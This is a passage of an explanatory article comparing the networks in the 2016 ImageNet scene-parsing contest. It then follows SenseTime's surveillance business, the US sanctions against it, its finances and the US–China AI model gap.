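| SenseCUSceneParsing, best single model | Training only | 55.38 |
| Adelaide, two models, several scales, CRFs | Not stated | 56.74 |
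| Adelaide, two models, several scales | Not stated | 56.62 |
| Adelaide, single model, several scales | Not stated | 56.41 |
| Adelaide, single model, one scale | Not stated | 55.39 |

CRFs, or conditional random fields, are a finishing step that smooths the labels.

Adelaide's best single model beat the winners' best by a full point, but the comparison is fair only if both teams tested at several scales. The winners did not state how they tested theirs, but they reported a mean IoU of 44.65 and a pixel accuracy of 81.58% for it on the validation set. Those scores are close to the multi-scale results in their later paper (44.94 and 81.69%) and well above the single-scale ones (43.81 and 80.88%), so they probably used several scales too. If they used only one, the two models tied in a fair comparison, so a single PSPNet was not the better model in either case.

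The winners gained more than Adelaide from combining models. Their largest ensemble, built on ResNets of three depths, scored 1.8 points more than their best single model, while Adelaide gained only 0.3 points from a second model and CRFs. Wu and colleagues wrote that they had managed to include only two kinds of pretrained network. They trained on four GPUs in one machine, and at their settings even a 152-layer ResNet needed more memory than a common 12-gigabyte GPU had.

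The winners' ensemble only equalled Adelaide's best entry when trained without the validation images. An ensemble trained with them scored 0.3 points more, about two thirds of the final margin. The extra images may not explain the whole gain, because the two ensembles may have differed in other ways. The same 2,000 images added 0.2 points for one other team and nothing for NTU-SP.

It isn't clear whether the University of Adelaide team also trained on the validation images. The ADE20K model it later released used only the training set, but its contest entry may have been different. Both teams used some networks pretrained on the contest's scene-classification photographs, so pretraining doesn't distinguish them.

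Results on other datasets give a similar picture. PSPNet reached a mean IoU of 85.4 on PASCAL VOC and 80.2 on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, both records at the time. For these it also trained on COCO images and on 20,000 roughly labelled street scenes respectively. Without the additional data, the two networks were almost equal:

| | PSPNet | Adelaide |
|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | 82.6 | 82.5 |
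| Cityscapes | 78.4 | 78.4 |

PSPNet used several scales in these tests and Adelaide used one.

PSPNet was clearly better than older systems built on the same ResNet. DeepLab, which also used 101 layers, had reached 79.7 on PASCAL VOC with COCO images and 70.4 on Cityscapes. But Adelaide's results show that pyramid pooling was not the only way to achieve such an improvement. Adelaide's network also gathered context, using two final layers with a dilation of 12 that together span 392 pixels. PSPNet won the contest because of its larger ensemble and probably because of the extra training images.

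### What later networks kept

Other researchers could easily check and reuse PSPNet. Zhao and colleagues released trained models for all three datasets and code to run them, though the ADE20K model had 50 layers instead of 269. They later published the full training code. Zhou and colleagues, who had organised the parsing contest, rebuilt the network. Pyramid pooling raised the mean IoU of their 50-layer version from 35.5 to 42.0, a larger gain than Zhao and colleagues had reported, but the gain was only 2.7 points with 18 layers.

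When ImageNet dropped scene parsing in 2017, the organisers ran it again as a separate contest. Eleven teams entered, half as many as in 2016, and the best scored 55.5, so PSPNet's 57.2 remained the record. Even the leading entries from the two years failed on a boat seen from an unusual angle, and all of them missed a car covered in mud.

UPerNet, published in 2018, applies pyramid pooling to the last layer of a network and combines the result with finer features from earlier layers. This makes dilated convolution unnecessary. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, it scored about the same as PSPNet. Researchers later used UPerNet to compare new image networks, including Microsoft Research Asia's Swin Transformer, which reached a mean IoU of 53.5 on ADE20K in 2021.

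Transformers have less need for a separate pooling step because they already combine information from the whole image. Pretraining quality now matters more. In 2025, DINOv3 reached 63.0 on ADE20K's validation images, 18 points more than PSPNet, again with its pretrained network left unchanged. With only a single linear layer on top, the same network scored about 56.

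## SenseTime and Chinese AI after the wins

SenseTime grew quickly after the contest by selling image-recognition software to businesses and city governments in China, but it did not report a profit until 2026. By then 80% of its revenue came from generative AI, a category that includes models that produce text, images or video, and the computing services that run them. Computer vision, the field of its ImageNet wins, brought in 17%.

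### Investors and customers

Tang and other members of his laboratory founded SenseTime in October 2014. Xu Li, who had a doctorate from CUHK, became its chief executive. The company raised $410 million in July 2017 and $600 million in April 2018, the latter in a round led by the internet company Alibaba. By the end of 2018 investors valued it at $7.7 billion, and the Chinese government had named it one of the country's AI "champions". Yicai Global's *SenseTime Revives Hong Kong IPO, Sheds Overseas Cornerstone Investors* (2021) puts its total funding at $5.2 billion over 12 rounds.

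In the prospectus for its 2021 stock-market listing, SenseTime told investors that it had won more than 70 first prizes in academic competitions. It earned most of its money from software licences, often sold with hardware from other firms. Revenue in 2020 was 3.45 billion yuan:

| Division | Revenue, million yuan | Share | Typical customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Business | 1,485 | 43% | Property managers, manufacturers, transport and financial firms |
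| Smart City | 1,369 | 40% | City governments and their departments |
| Smart Life | 434 | 13% | Makers of phones and apps, healthcare providers |
| Smart Auto | 158 | 5% | Car companies |

SenseTime's Smart City software analyses video from a city's cameras and sends alerts to officials. Several Chinese police departments also used the company's systems to find suspects in recorded footage. The number of cities served rose from 21 at the end of 2018 to 119 in June 2021. Smart City was the largest division in the first half of 2021, with 48% of revenue.

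### Did government contracts help Chinese AI firms innovate?

A face-recognition firm that works for the police may gain access to far more video of faces than it could collect itself. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, asked whether this access helps such firms develop products for other customers. They describe a firm's output of commercial software, $q_c$, and government software, $q_g$, as follows, leaving out fixed traits of the firm and the contract:

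$$q_c = F_c(d_g, d_p, s, n_c), \qquad q_g = F_g(d_g, d_p, s, n_g)$$

The firm can use government data $d_g$, private data $d_p$ and shared tools $s$ for commercial and government software at once, but it must divide its staff and equipment between the two ($n_c$ and $n_g$). A police contract therefore gives the firm data that may improve its commercial products, but may also take engineers away from them. The model alone does not determine which effect is larger.

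The economists matched nearly all of China's face-recognition firms to their government contracts and to the official register of software products. They called a police contract data-rich if the local authorities had bought more high-resolution cameras than the median prefecture, and data-scarce otherwise. Comparing the two helped separate the effect of data from that of the money, reputation or political connections that any police contract might bring. The two groups of firms had shown no difference in output before the contracts. Over three years, firms with data-rich contracts released about two more commercial products than firms with data-scarce ones. They also released more government software, so the police work did not crowd out their other work.

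A second study, *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), examined why local authorities bought the technology. Police purchases of face recognition rose in the quarter after local unrest. Weather that usually encourages protest had less effect in places that had already bought more of the technology. Firms that won a police contract in an area with recent unrest had produced about ten more software products two years later, a rise of 49%, and became three times as likely to start exporting.

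The economists note that most of these products were small advances and do not claim that repression is the main source of Chinese AI innovation. Both studies count registered products, and those counts are weak evidence of how accurate the software was. They also report averages across firms, so they don't show how much SenseTime gained.

Police video cannot have contributed directly to CUImage's win on provided data, because that ranking excluded models trained on other data. The contracts better explain how SenseTime and its competitors found a market so soon afterwards.

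### American sanctions and the Hong Kong listing

In November 2017 SenseTime set up a "smart policing" company with Leon, a surveillance supplier in Xinjiang, the region where China has detained large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities. SenseTime sold its stake in April 2019. That October the US Commerce Department put SenseTime's Beijing subsidiary on its Entity List, which restricts the sale of American goods, software and technology to listed companies. The department cited human rights abuses against minorities in Xinjiang. It also listed Hikvision, the runner-up in detection at ImageNet 2016, at the same time.

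On 10 December 2021, the day SenseTime was due to set the price of its shares, the US Treasury barred Americans from investing in the company. The Treasury said a SenseTime subsidiary had developed programs that could determine a person's ethnicity, with a particular focus on identifying Uyghurs. SenseTime denied the accusations and said it had been caught up in a geopolitical dispute.

The company postponed the listing and reopened it ten days later without its overseas cornerstone investors (buyers who commit to a block of shares in advance). Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Giant SenseTime's Shares Pop on Delayed Hong Kong Debut* (2021) names several Chinese cornerstone investors in the reopened offering, including a state-backed investor from Shanghai and a tourism company from Taizhou. Trading began on 30 December. The ban changed who could buy the shares and delayed the sale by less than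 a month. In April 2026 SenseTime sold new shares at HK$1.91 each, about half the HK$3.85 investors paid in 2021.

### Losses and the turn to generative AI

SenseTime's largest reported losses came mostly from an accounting rule. Before the listing, it had raised money by issuing preferred shares, which it had to record as debt at their current value. When the company's estimated value rose, the debt rose too, and SenseTime booked the increase as a loss. This accounts for 10.6 billion of the 12.2 billion yuan it lost in 2020. The adjusted loss for that year, which excludes such items and payments to staff in shares, was 0.7 billion yuan.

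SenseTime's preferred shares became ordinary shares at the listing, but its underlying business then got worse. The company reported an adjusted loss of 4.7 billion yuan for 2022, more than its revenue. It had gone from 922 Smart Business customers to 717 in a year, although the number of cities it served rose to 162.

In April 2023 SenseTime introduced SenseNova, its family of generative models. Tang died that December, and the share price fell 18%. The company's workforce fell from more than 5,000 in mid-2021 to 2,668 in mid-2026. Part of its generative AI revenue now comes from running models, including those of four outside developers, on its computers.

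SenseTime's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports a profit of 617 million yuan on revenue of 2.91 billion. Most of the improvement over the adjusted result came from companies in which SenseTime had invested, several of which had listed their own shares:

| First half of 2026 | Million yuan |
|---|---|
| Reported profit | 617.3 |
| Remove unrealised gains on investments | -4,446.3 |
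| Add back the part of those gains owed to outside investors in its funds | +3,197.6 |
| Add back staff pay in shares | +225.4 |
| Add back losses on preferred shares | +20.1 |
| Adjusted result | -385.9 |

The adjusted result still includes a gain of 521 million yuan from disposing of subsidiaries. Without that gain, the loss would have been about 907 million. Even so, the business had improved. The adjusted loss a year earlier had been 1.18 billion, and since then gross profit had risen by a third and research spending had fallen by 17%.

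SenseTime also had trouble collecting payment. Caixin's *商汤上半年营收扭亏 三年以上应收账款占比近五成* (2026) reported that 46.3% of its trade receivables had been outstanding for more than three years. Those sales date from before July 2023, so most of them probably belong to the older computer-vision business. SenseTime had already set aside 3.28 billion yuan for unpaid bills, slightly more than the 3.26 billion in this oldest group, so the old debts need not cause large new losses. But the company had still not collected much of the revenue it reported in those years.

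Growth then accelerated. SenseTime (2026) reported revenue of 3.79 billion yuan for the first nine months of 2026, up 30.4% from a year earlier, with a gross margin of 43.4%. In the third quarter, revenue rose by about 60% and generative AI revenue more than doubled.

### How observers read Chinese AI research in 2016 and 2017

Officials and journalists who wrote about China's progress at the time paid more attention to its research output than to ImageNet. *China's Artificial-Intelligence Boom* (2017), an article in The Atlantic, reports that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence moved its annual conference because the original dates clashed with Chinese New Year. Researchers in China and the United States had almost equal numbers of papers at the meeting. In October 2016, a month after the contest results, the White House had noted in its strategic plan for AI research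 that China had overtaken the United States as the largest publisher of journal articles on deep learning.

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at Baidu, told the magazine that the clever new ideas in network architecture still came from the United States, while Chinese researchers were very good at finding applications for existing ideas. The 2016 entries partly fit this description, since most combined and refined published methods. But the most important of those methods, ResNet, was a new architecture developed in Beijing, though at an American company's laboratory.

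Ng also noticed that Chinese researchers could read work published in English, while few English speakers could follow discussion in Chinese. After a conference in Barcelona, he saw summaries of the talks appear quickly in Chinese but found none in English.

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The council ranked China second in the world for scientific papers and invention patents, and counted visual recognition among the fields where the country already led. But it acknowledged a lack of major original results and large gaps in basic theory and advanced chips.

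### Where the winners went

Members of the winning teams spread across universities and companies. Xiaogang Wang stayed at SenseTime, which he had co-founded, and later became chairman of Ace Robotics, a robot developer that grew out of the company. Wanli Ouyang taught at the University of Sydney and then joined the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Hengshuang Zhao, first author on the PSPNet paper, became a professor at the University of Hong Kong.

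Junjie Yan of the CUImage team is almost certainly the Yan Junjie who founded MiniMax, a developer of generative models, in late 2021. The founder earned his doctorate at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and is a former vice-president of SenseTime. The CUImage member also worked at the academy, on the CRAFT detector, and was at SenseTime by 2016.

According to Caixin, MiniMax earned $117 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. By August its annualised recurring revenue had reached $800 million, close to SenseTime's total first-half revenue, which annualises to about $870 million. SenseTime had trained a future competitor, much as Microsoft's Beijing laboratory had trained researchers who later worked elsewhere.

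### Using AI across the economy

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that a country's long-term power depends more on its ability to spread new technology through its economy than on its ability to produce it, because a general-purpose technology raises productivity only once many ordinary firms have adopted it. His example is the United States in the late nineteenth century, which trailed European countries in much of science but was better at putting new machinery to use. He thinks people who judge China by its papers, patents and leading companies overestimate its position, because it has been weaker at spreading technology than at producing it.

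On this view, a contest win is evidence only of the ability to produce advances. SenseTime's sales offer some evidence of use, since 162 cities had its software by the end of 2022, but city governments buying camera systems are a narrow part of the economy. The Chinese government has since made adoption a goal. Caixin Global's *Year in Review* (2026) reports that in August 2025 the State Council set targets for AI use in six key sectors of over 70% by 2027 and over 90% by 2030. The targets don't show how many firms use AI or what they gain from it.

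### How far apart are American and Chinese models?

Stanford University concluded in its 2026 AI Index that the performance gap between American and Chinese models had effectively closed, according to State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?*. One common measure is LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In January 2024 the best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3% on its rating scale, and by February 2025 the lead had fallen to 1.7%. When State of AI last updated its page, before October 2026, Chinese models had reached the top five but had never taken and held first place.

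Chinese and American models look less evenly matched when the gap is measured in time. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one scale and tracks how long Chinese models take to reach a level an American model has already reached. In January 2026, it estimated that the delay had averaged seven months since 2023, ranging from four to fourteen months.

The two findings can both be true because models improve quickly. DeepSeek, a Chinese company backed by a hedge fund, released its R1 model in January 2025, four months after OpenAI first showed o1. State of AI reports that R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition, compared with 79.2% for o1, and 49.2% on a set of programming tasks, compared with 48.9%. R1 had closed the gap on those tests, but OpenAI had already announced o1's successor, o3, in December.

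The choice of test also matters. Two models may get similar votes on everyday questions but differ greatly on long programming tasks. Developers can also tune a model to a popular benchmark, much as ImageNet teams could tune theirs to the validation images.

State of AI lists DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team, Moonshot AI and Zhipu as the four Chinese developers closest to the frontier. SenseTime is not among them. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu were founded as companies after CUHK and SenseTime won in 2016.
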